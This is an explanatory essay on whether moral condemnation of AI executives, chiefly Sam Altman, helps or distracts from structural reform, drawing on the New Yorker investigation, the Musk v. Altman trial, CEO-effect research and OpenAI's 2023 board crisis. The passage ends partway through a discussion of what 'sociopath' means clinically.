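# Blaming AI Executives: Does Moral Condemnation of Individuals Help or Distract from Structural Reform?

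## What is the dispute over blaming AI executives?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and the men who lead them are public figures: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; and Elon Musk, who owns xAI. In 2026, much of the public criticism of these companies focused on these men, especially on whether they tell the truth. Several writers who are also critical of the companies objected that talk about an executive's character draws attention away from the laws, ownership and competition that would push anyone in the job to act the same way. Others replied that character matters a great deal when a few people hold this much power. Most people in both camps want some outside control over the companies, but the camps disagree about whether anger at a particular person helps achieve it.

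### The New Yorker investigation

The dispute sharpened on April 6, 2026, when The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They drew on more than a hundred interviews, internal memos, Slack messages and private notes, according to Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*. They began with a week in 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors, according to The Spokesman-Review.

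Two insiders had put their complaints in writing. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled memos from Slack messages and personnel documents. One memo reportedly opened with the word "Lying". Tech Brew reports that Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, kept more than 200 pages of notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's summary of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

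Landymore's *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath* retells an episode from Amodei's notes. In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and many at the company feared that Microsoft would override its safety commitments. Amodei showed Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to them. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei discovered a new provision that canceled his top demand. According to the notes, Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud to him.

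Other allegations vary a lot in seriousness. In a radio interview about the article, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that people accused Altman of concealing some of his financial interests and of deceiving board members and executives about the safety tests a product required. Farrow also said that Altman had apparently claimed to be a former champion ping-pong player, then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says this was probably a joke. The reporters found a pattern rather than a single decisive document, which Marantz said was why the piece needed 16,000 words.

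Some of the main witnesses to the pattern had reasons to dislike Altman. Sutskever had tried to remove him, and Amodei runs a competitor. But Amodei took his notes while he still worked at OpenAI, before he had a rival company to promote, and Farrow said that a majority of the sources had found they could not rely on "any baseline of truth" in what Altman told them.

The word "sociopath" in the headlines has two main sources. An unnamed OpenAI board member told the reporters that Altman was "unconstrained by truth" and had two traits that rarely go together, a strong desire to be liked in any given interaction and "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the possible consequences of deceiving someone. Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who was in the start-up incubator Y Combinator's 2005 class with Altman, warned a friend shortly before his death in 2013 that Altman could never be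 trusted, calling him "a sociopath" who "would do anything."

The board member said "almost" and was describing a lack of concern about the effects of deception. Swartz used the word "sociopath" without qualification, but his remark is known only secondhand, and he made it about three years before OpenAI existed, so it cannot be a judgment on how Altman runs an AI company. Landymore still wrote, based on the board member's remark, that an OpenAI board member had alleged Altman was a literal "sociopath". Tom's Guide took the same remark to be about his leadership style.

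Altman conceded part of the charge. He talked to the reporters about being a people pleaser and having changed over time. Later that week, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, he published a blog post that called the article "incendiary", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports. He admitted to mistakes, described himself as "conflict-averse" and wrote that he was "not proud of handling myself badly" in the fight with the old board. He also pointed to a problem beyond his own conduct. According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he compared the AI industry's power struggles to the "Ring of Power", which corrupts whoever holds it in Tolkien's novels.

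Altman's defenders credit him with OpenAI's rapid growth and say he moves as fast as the competition requires. Others take a middle position. Sue Yoon, a former board member, told the reporters that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" but "too caught up in his own self-belief". Farrow also does not think Altman is a villain, and suspects that he often believes what he says as he says it. One blogger, in *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026), found very little new in the article and thought the rhetoric around AI had become too extreme.

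Farrow also said that rivals had been circulating lurid claims about Altman's private life, and that some of the dossiers came from intermediaries whom Musk was paying. (Musk declined an interview.) The reporters found nothing to support the most persistent claim and concluded that it appeared to be untrue. Farrow complained that the thin and false stories obscured the real criticism. So the reporters who did most to put Altman's character in the news also worried about distraction, though they feared that bad charges against a person would crowd out better ones.

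### Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and others

Altman drew the most criticism in 2026, but critics say much the same about his peers. Bode, in *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, groups Altman with Musk and Zuckerberg and blames technology reporters, who in Bode's view treat rich men as sages because they are rich. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* calls the industry's leaders "greedy monopolists". Its case against Zuckerberg includes a Reuters report on an internal Meta document that attributed 10 percent of the company's revenue to ads for scams and banned goods. A Meta spokesperson called the document "rough and overly inclusive", and Zuckerberg has long maintained that Meta's platforms put power in people's hands. The New Republic's case against Musk includes the millions of sexualized fake images made by his chatbot Grok. Musk later disabled the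 image feature on X but left it available elsewhere.

That essay has demonic artwork at the top, but it also explains the industry's behavior without relying on villains. Washington mostly left technology firms alone as they grew, and a 1996 law shields them from liability for what users post. Four companies plan to spend $670 billion on AI in a single year, and people who have staked that much money tend to resist regulation. The essay both condemns individuals and explains their incentives, with no sign that the writer had to choose between the two.

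Critics blame Anthropic's leaders too. In September 2026 Kayyem (2026), who writes about security for The Atlantic, named Altman, Musk and Amodei as the men who had ruined her weekend, and added that the tools now exist to criminally punish those who threaten everyone else's right to stay alive. A month later, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputed a different accusation, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warn about the dangers of AI in bad faith, to raise their share prices or to get rules that shut out competitors. He argued that these leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

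Executives do this to their critics too. In lectures in autumn 2025, Peter Thiel, chairman of the data company Palantir, said the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development.

### Musk v. Altman

In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman faced each other before a federal jury in Oakland, California. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and contributed $38 million in its first years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning the organization toward making money without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side* reports that he wanted the court to restore OpenAI's nonprofit status, remove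 Altman from its board, and award more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft.

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW (2026).

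The verdict settled very little about anyone's honesty. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the claims failed under a three-year time limit (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also never reached OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from the board, a remedy aimed at one man, and to restore the nonprofit, which would have changed the rules for whoever ran the company next. Newspapers nonetheless tended to present the case as a feud between billionaires.

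### The objection, and the answer to it

Before the trial was over, the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote the OpenAI history *Empire of AI*, dismissed it as a distraction. In a passage The New Republic quotes with approval, she wrote that nothing about the trial or OpenAI's financial structure "will change the imperial drive of these companies" to pile up data and capital, displace workers and embed themselves in the state. Hao was discounting the structural half of Musk's lawsuit as well as the personal half. On her view, a nonprofit OpenAI under a new chief would still compete in the same industry for the same resources.

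The New Republic contrasted the feud with what it saw as the real contest, local opposition to data centers. Residents and town governments blocked or stalled nearly 50 projects in 2025, together worth at least $156 billion, and another 20, worth almost $42 billion, in the first half of 2026. Those campaigns opposed specific projects and did not depend on anyone's opinion of Sam Altman.

Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho*, published the week after the New Yorker investigation, made the same point. It argued that neither Altman's rise nor his fall is the story that matters, because the sector would go on demanding scale, speed and freedom from the public interest "no matter who wears the industry crown".

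In an October interview, Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, though he said nobody should accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). In *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, Aronoff (2026) thought the remark was bad and the attention was worse. The column also ran under the headline *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, with a subheading saying that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Jacobin argues that Altman himself makes no difference, while Aronoff argues that even hostile discussion of him helps him.

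Others defend scrutiny of individual executives because of the power they hold. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus asked readers whether they would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" to release a future OpenAI model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. If one person makes that decision, that person's honesty is a matter of public concern. People inside OpenAI had reasoned similarly. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental task a person can). Fortune (2025) recounts that Hao's reporting made public this remark and similar doubts from Sutskever. Although Hao called the trial a distraction, she had done as much as almost anyone to document the case against Altman's leadership.

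Farrow made the point more generally. He said that in 2023 people in the industry had not yet settled whether to hold AI executives to the ordinary standards of business or to demand "an elevated level of integrity". Altman's return helped settle it in favor of the ordinary standards. Marcus criticizes Altman's character, but he also wants outside review of Altman's decisions, a rule that would make sense for an honest chief executive too. The New Yorker material makes his argument more urgent. It is uncertain whether existing law could provide such a check. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed possible fraud, safety problems and national security concerns at OpenAI, and ended by asking whether any of it was enough to correct the company's course.

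### Acts, traits and rules

People on both sides use "blame" to mean several different things, which is part of the trouble. The 2019 Microsoft episode helps to separate these meanings because one can state the complaint in three ways.

The episode can be described as an act, in which Altman agreed to a safety demand and then denied the existence of a clause that canceled it. It can also be described in terms of a trait, that Altman is a liar or, in the board member's phrase, "unconstrained by truth". A third description is about rules and doesn't mention Altman. In that version, a safety commitment at OpenAI rested on an understanding between two executives, a clause in a commercial contract could undo it, and no outsider had to approve the change or even hear of it.

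Each version calls for different evidence and leads to a different demand. The contract and the people in the room could settle whether Altman denied the clause, and the fitting response is for him to answer for it. One denial cannot establish a trait, so the reporters needed a hundred interviews and included small stories like the ping-pong one. If the trait is real, the natural demand is that he leave. The complaint about rules would hold even if Amodei misremembered the whole conversation, because the gap in the rules would still need to be closed.

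The emotions differ too. *Moral anger* is a person's anger at whoever they hold responsible for an act they judge to be wrong. *Moral outrage* is moral anger at a wrong done to others or to a shared norm, and people often express it in public. Amodei, who had negotiated the list himself, had grounds for moral anger in 2019; a reader who has never met either man and is furious on the public's behalf feels moral outrage. *Contempt* is looking down on a person as bad or worthless, whereas anger is about what the person did. "He lied about the clause" can express anger and leaves room for an apology, while "He is a sociopath" is usually closer to contempt and leaves almost no room for one. These feelings belong to the practice of *blame*, which is holding someone responsible for a wrong and responding to them accordingly, sometimes quite calmly.

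A *character explanation* attributes conduct to a lasting trait of the person, such as dishonesty. A *structural explanation* attributes it to the person's position, including its incentives, rules, ownership and competition. *Structural reform* changes those rules or incentives in a way that binds whoever holds the position.

Farrow and Marantz use both kinds of explanation, sometimes within a few minutes of each other. In early 2026 Altman publicly backed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance while, according to Marantz, privately negotiating for the same contract. That sounds like another of Altman's deceptions, but Marantz went on to say that Altman, Amodei and Musk all seem to think "anything is worth doing to win that competition", since they believe the stakes are existential. This second explanation attributes the behavior of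 three men with very different temperaments to a race.

### Three claims inside "it is a distraction"

The charge of distraction bundles together three claims, and a person can accept any of them while rejecting the others.

One claim is that leaders' characters explain little of what AI companies do. Jacobin makes this claim, and it is most of Hao's. If it is right, a scrupulously honest successor to Altman would soon make much the same decisions, under the same pressure from investors and rivals. The relevant evidence is what happens to firms when their leaders change, and whether firms with very different leaders behave alike.

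Another claim is that blaming executives lowers public support for reform. Aronoff's column depends on something like this. Time spent debating Altman's sincerity might take attention away from a bill, or people who have found a culprit might feel that the matter is closed. The claim is about readers and voters, so it could be true even if Altman's character explained everything OpenAI has done. But blame could instead raise support for reform, if anger at a person is what gets people to care about a bill.

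The last claim is that campaigns aimed at named people fail. The target may keep their position, as Altman did after his board fired him and Musk sued him. Or the target may lose it without anything else changing. Hao expected the trial in Musk's lawsuit to bring no wider change, whoever won. A campaign that fails to remove its target can still bring documents to light or lead to a new law.

How much an executive's personality matters is a separate question from whether critics should focus on it. Someone who thinks personality explains almost nothing might still want activists to put Altman's face on posters, because posters about corporate governance don't draw crowds. Someone who thinks his honesty is among the most important facts about the future of AI might still want columnists to write about something else.

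## How much do leaders' characters explain what AI companies do?

Management researchers have spent half a century studying a general version of Jacobin's claim that it does not matter who is in charge. In 1972 Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor tried to calculate how much of the difference between large companies' results is associated with who leads them. Published estimates of that share, now called the *CEO effect*, range from about 2 percent to nearly 40 percent. Much of the variation comes from differences in how researchers calculate it.

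### How researchers estimate the CEO effect

A researcher starts with yearly results for a thousand or more companies, usually return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns. These results vary a great deal. The researcher first estimates how much of the variation the calendar year accounts for, since a recession hurts almost every company, and then how much more the industry, the company and the individual chief executive each account for, in that order. The extra variation that the chief executives account for is called the CEO effect.

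Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, give a typical result from an earlier study. The year accounted for 3.6 percent of the variation in company performance, the industry for 11.8 percent, the company for 19.1 percent and the chief executive for 13.4 percent, leaving just over half unexplained. Most estimates of the CEO effect are near 15 percent.

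The order in which researchers enter the factors matters a lot. A company's good results overlap with its chief's, and the method credits the overlap to whichever factor is entered first. When Quigley and Graffin entered the executives first, the CEO effect rose from 18 percent to 52.8 percent. That order greatly overstates the effect of executives, but the usual order slightly understates it, because a company with a long run of excellent leaders looks like an excellent company.

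A CEO effect of 15 percent describes differences in profits, not the share of profits the boss produces, and the boss's influence can be harmful. Timothy Quigley said of one newly appointed chief, in *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get* (2015), that his impact would certainly be large "but it could be negative." The method also cannot detect behavior that competition pushes every company in an industry to adopt, because that behavior produces no variation between them. Hao's complaint about the "imperial drive" of the AI companies is mostly about what they have in common, so even a large CEO effect would not refute it.

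### How chance can look like leadership

Suppose a die roll sets a company's profit each year, whatever its leaders decide. Ann runs the company for three years and rolls 1, 5 and 3. Ben runs it for the next three and rolls 6, 3 and 6. Ann averages 3 and Ben averages 5, so a business magazine praises Ben for a difference that came from chance.

The average of all six rolls is 4. If you square each roll's distance from 4 and add up the squares, the total variation is 9 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 20. If you then replace each roll with the average for the person in charge, 3 for Ann and 5 for Ben, every value is 1 away from 4, so the six squares add up to 6. Knowing who was in charge therefore "explains" 6/20, or 30 percent, of the variation, even though every result came from a dice roll.

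These rolls aren't especially lucky either. Six results contain five independent differences, and one of the five is the difference between Ann and Ben, so chance alone makes the executives appear to explain a fifth of the variation on average. If Ann and Ben had each served ten years, the share would be one nineteenth, or about 5 percent. The problem is worse when tenures are short, as many chief executives' are.

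In 2014, Markus Fitza tested how much of the measured CEO effect could be due to chance. He found a CEO effect of 17.7 percent in real company data. He then replaced every profit figure with a random number, kept the executives and their dates in place, and reran the analysis 100 times. The random numbers produced an average CEO effect of 13.3 percent. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5 percent clearly stood out from chance. According to Carrier Management (2015), this means luck could account for over 70 percent of the effect that earlier studies had measured.

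Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise and attributed 18 percent of the variation in real profits to executives, compared with 11 percent for random profits. Chance alone would produce about 11 percent, because their sample had 2,228 more executives than companies over 20,348 yearly results. But they objected to subtracting one figure from the other, because the random data is all noise and real profits contain less of it, so chance contributes less to the executives' share in the real data. The standard correction, adjusted R-squared, gave 13 percent for the real data and zero for the random data. A multilevel model, which accounts for executives being grouped within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8 percent and 0.1 percent respectively.

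This seems right for luck that changes from year to year, but luck can also last for a whole tenure. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited an ignition recall at General Motors caused by decisions made years earlier. They argue that such luck should cancel out over many executives, since it makes some look more distinctive than they are and others less. I doubt that it cancels in the way they need, because the CEO effect measures the spread among executives, and luck unrelated to ability widens that spread on average. In *How much do CEOs really matter*, Fitza (2017) replied that more realistic assumptions about chance restore his original conclusion.

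Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, estimate a CEO effect on return on assets of 38.5 percent, much larger than older methods find, by comparing each chief with the situation he or she inherited. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes*, illustrate the method with a company whose three successive chiefs score 5, 10 and 12. The older methods compare the second chief with the company's average of 9, a difference of 1 point. Hambrick and Quigley's method gives a difference of 5.

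Other studies find almost no CEO effect. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing who runs a company helps a model predict results outside the data it was trained on. Across 1,245 companies and 20 years it barely helped, and the same was true of close to 100 alternative models. Estimates also depend on the outcome measured. *Do we overestimate the impact of CEOs on company performance* (Hinks, 2021) reports a study that attributed 2 percent of the variation in stock returns to chief executives and 11 percent to global changes.

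These figures don't separate character from skill, strategy, contacts and timing, so a leader's dishonesty can account for only part of the true effect, whatever its size.

### When the boss is suddenly gone

Boards usually replace a chief executive when something else is also going wrong, which makes it hard to tell what the new person changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying what happens to companies when a chief executive dies or falls ill, because boards don't choose those events.

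Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, collected 449 deaths of sitting chief executives at American public companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. After the sudden deaths, the share price fell by an average of 1.72 percent on the day of the announcement, and average profitability hardly changed. But reactions varied widely. In a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13 percent, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11 percent, because investors were glad the person was gone. The initial reaction also predicted how the company did later, so investors were not just panicking.

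The gap between young and old was widest for founders. Shares fell 5.92 percent on average after the sudden death of a young founder and rose 7.04 percent after the death of an old one. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, so their ability, whether high or low, would have a larger effect. This matters for AI because founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

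Hospital stays allow a different test, since the same person is in the job before and after. *Do CEOs Matter* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses records from nearly 13,000 Danish firms, mostly small and medium-sized. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, reports that when a chief executive spent five to seven days in hospital, profitability fell by 7 percent that year. Illness among other senior managers had a much smaller effect. The drop was larger in fast-growing firms, in industries that depend on skilled people, and in firms that concentrate power at the top. These traits seem to fit AI companies, though most of the Danish firms were far smaller than OpenAI. A company can also suffer from its chief executive's absence even if another candidate would have done the job equally well.

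*CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the difference between one boss and another. It covers every firm in Hungary from 1992 to 2022 and compares real changes of chief executive with made-up ones at firms whose leadership was stable. A better chief executive raised performance by 3 percent and a worse one lowered it by 2 percent, which are real but modest effects.

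### Conduct rather than profit

Altman's critics accuse him of deceiving people and neglecting safety, so profit is an odd test of their case. A chief executive also has more direct control over how a company behaves than over whether it prospers.

Wernicke and colleagues applied Hambrick and Quigley's method to companies' behavior, using ratings of American companies' social responsibility that cover the treatment of employees, the environment, human rights, product safety and similar matters. Chief executives accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in these ratings. Boards might have been changing the chief executive and the policy at the same time, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 359 departures caused by death, ill health or ordinary retirement, and got 26.9 percent.

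The ratings also include "concerns", which are potential problems that raters flagged. These are the closest the ratings come to measuring wrongdoing, and the CEO effect was lowest here, at 21.2 percent. The company's condition before the chief executive arrived accounted for 35.7 percent of the variation and its industry for 13.5 percent, together more than twice the chief executive's share. Even that share of about a fifth is probably too high, because this method attributes more to executives than the others do. A rater's flag is also a crude measure of wrongdoing, and it doesn't show whether the chief executive lied to anyone.

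Wernicke and colleagues found a larger effect in industries that give executives more freedom of choice (32.7 percent, compared with 27 percent). They excluded heavily regulated industries from their sample. Frontier AI has had few binding rules, so the people in charge probably matter more there than in, say, banking. If so, regulation would make their characters matter less.

### Five days without Altman

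OpenAI ran something like the experiment that these researchers would want, and it lasted five days. The company had an unusual structure in which, Lawfare explains, a nonprofit board controlled the business and had a legal duty to a mission of safe AI that "benefits all of humanity", instead of a duty to investors. People in the industry admired this. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that on November 10, 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked an audience at a conference in Paris whether they would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being", meaning Zuckerberg's Meta.

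A week later the board fired Altman. Sutskever, who was also a director, later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reports. Murati, who became interim chief executive, testified in 2026 that she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the same jury that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered him little justification. When Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes, Quartz (2026) reports.

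The board had the legal power to fire Altman but could not keep him out. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). He returned five days after the firing, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left.

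The staff who threatened to leave did not necessarily trust Altman's honesty. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter demanding his return. According to an account on Sarkari Forms, she told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. So at least one signatory was reasoning about structure, expecting the people and the technology to carry on under another owner whatever the board decided.

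The episode doesn't fit neatly with the view that chief executives are interchangeable, though, since employees threatened to quit over the loss of one. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for over a decade offers a third explanation, that power belongs to the few people who can build a leading model rather than to the boss or the market. One technologist put their number at perhaps 100, and losing them could be fatal for a lab, so when they want a boss back, they get him back. But the essay concedes that leaders control the budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars for a single model, and that employees who resign in protest are soon replaced.

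### Would a rival fill the gap?

The replacement argument holds that if one executive declines to do something profitable, someone else will do it. Disconnect's *Better founders won't fix Silicon Valley* makes this argument even though it calls the current executives "terrible people". Its main example is Google, whose founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote as doctoral students that advertising would compromise a search engine. At Google, they introduced advertising with guardrails, then dropped the guardrails as the pressure for growth increased.

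This is good evidence that circumstances change people, since Brin and Page were the same men throughout. It is weaker evidence that any other pair would have done the same, which the essay mostly takes for granted. The essay does allow for exceptions, such as Wikipedia, which is still a nonprofit, and the messaging app Signal. A reader's comment points out that Jimmy Wales co-founded both Wikipedia and the commercial site Fandom, which the reader thinks "has sunk into complete garbage." This is only one case, but it is a useful comparison because the founder is the same and the legal structures differ.

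According to Marantz, Altman was pursuing the Pentagon contract while Amodei held out against some military uses. Their choices affected what each company did but may have made little difference to what the Pentagon could buy. People who argue about whether replacing an executive would matter often confuse the effect on one company with the effect on the wider outcome.

Amodei and Altman now say similar things about the pace of AI development. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay saying that companies must slow down their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. That same weekend Altman also argued for pacing AI development and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. Amodei's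 notes are part of the case against Altman, yet both men now describe the same collective action problem, which is about the best evidence there is for the structural explanation.

The comparison with xAI suggests that leaders do make a difference. Campbell, who testified against OpenAI's leadership, said that OpenAI had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, but also that Musk's company probably had a worse approach to safety. Competition with OpenAI did not obviously require Grok to produce sexualized fake images of people. The argument that someone else would do the same is strong when a customer will buy from another company instead, but weak when the harm comes from carelessness.

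Accounts also differ on how much choice OpenAI's leaders had. According to Lawfare, a pure nonprofit could not have paid for the computing power, so OpenAI had to set up a profit-making arm in 2019. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial products need enormous computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If she is right, the pressure came from the leaders' decision to compete at the frontier, and a different leader could have decided otherwise.

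### Companies founded out of distrust

AI leaders' opinions of each other have partly shaped the industry that supposedly constrains them. Musk, Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 largely because they did not want Google to control the most powerful AI. Musk left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his work at Tesla. According to Altman, as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk had wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his control to pass to his children after his death. Musk told the jury that he was defending OpenAI's original safety mission.

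Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023 (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Sutskever left the year after Altman's failed dismissal and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab. So four of Altman's best-known accusers have gone on to lead competing companies. The Brookings essay compares this to 1957, when eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor and founded Fairchild, which helped create Silicon Valley.

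This very likely intensified the race, though it's hard to say by how much. Each new lab raises money by promising to match or beat the others, and each one makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, especially when the people who would have to sign it have called each other liars under oath or in private notes. But Google and Meta had the money and staff to compete anyway, and investors would have made offers to such scarce researchers even if they had all admired Altman. The Brookings essay also argues that labs with different values help by showing that other approaches are viable and by putting pressure on the companies their founders left.

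Character and structure are hard to separate as explanations of what AI companies do. Critics who say that competition makes Altman's character irrelevant are pointing to competitors that exist partly because of what people thought of his character. Leaving OpenAI was a reasonable response to distrust for each person who left, but together the departures may have increased the competitive pressure on everyone, including the most careful.

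### When one person matters more

Return on assets reflects a year of mostly ordinary choices, and averaging it over thousands of companies can hide the cases where a single decision matters enormously. The worry about AI concerns a few such decisions that a company may get only one chance at, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had a rule that applied to whoever was in charge, and one false statement from its chief executive was enough to get around it. A structural explanation has to account for this, because a company's internal rules work only if its leaders tell the truth to the people who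 enforce them.

Weak boards make the problem worse. Research on founders suggests that leaders' faults do the most damage when the leaders are hard to remove, as a bad leader would be at both OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's directors know that Altman returned within days of being fired in November 2023, and that most of the directors who fired him left the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, so the board has little power to remove him.

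### Toner and McCauley's argument for regulation

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman, defended the dismissal in a 2024 article for The Economist. According to Editor & Publisher, they wrote that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behavior" had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols". Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that they also cited senior leaders who had accused him of creating "a toxic culture of lying". Despite this harsh judgment of Altman's character, they called for governments to regulate the whole industry rather than for a better chief executive, because "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives."

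Their argument is roughly this. OpenAI had about the strongest internal check of any AI company, a board with no duty to investors and the power to fire the CEO. The board came to believe that the CEO was misleading it and fired him. Within days, people with a lot of money and work at stake had reversed the decision. If that check failed, weaker ones at other companies will probably fail too, so the check has to come from outside.

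The new board rejected their account. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined it when Altman returned, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

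Even if Taylor and Summers are right about Altman, much of the argument still holds, because the board could not remove a chief executive it had lost confidence in, and the next board might have better reasons to try. Perhaps the directors handled the firing badly, by giving the staff almost no explanation, and a more skillful board would have won. But a safeguard is weak if it works only when five or six part-time directors can outmaneuver a popular founder over a weekend.

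Judgments of character still matter somewhat, because a board can act only on what it knows, and it learns most of that from the chief executive. Internal oversight might be good enough for a long time if that person is honest, but otherwise the board may be useless well before anyone thinks of firing him. Outside regulators with the power to demand documents, or auditors of the kind Toner has proposed, would not have to rely on his word. So Toner and McCauley's distrust of one man is a reason to want rules that would bind an honest successor as well.

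They also worried about who would write the rules. They urged policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies and to watch for loopholes and for regulations that shield established firms from competition. A month before their article appeared, the Department of Homeland Security had announced a 22-member board, including Altman, to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure.

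## What does it mean to call an executive a sociopath?

Toner and McCauley made their case against Altman without psychiatric terms. The unnamed director who spoke of an "almost sociopathic lack of concern" did use one, as Swartz had years earlier. Headline writers then repeated the word. Psychiatrists stopped using it as a diagnosis more than fifty years ago.

### Sociopathy, antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy

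The American Psychiatric Association's first diagnostic manual, in 1952, had a category called "sociopathic personality disturbance" for people whose main trouble was their conduct toward society. The 1968 edition dropped it. The current manual has antisocial personality disorder, which it describes as a "pervasive pattern of disregard for, and violation of, the rights of others" (quoted in Gary, Bienvenu and colleagues, *Antisocial Personality Disorder*). Isolated crimes are not enough for a diagnosis. The person must be at least 18 and must have shown signs of conduct disorder (serious aggression, theft, lying or rule-breaking) before age 15.

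*Psychopathy* is a separate concept that the manual does not list as a diagnosis. It depends more on a person's feelings and manner, such as callousness, shallow emotion and charm, while antisocial personality disorder depends mostly on harmful behavior, as *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains. A hot-tempered burglar who feels terrible afterwards might have the disorder without being a psychopath. In everyday speech, "sociopath" and "psychopath" both mean someone who hurts people and doesn't care.

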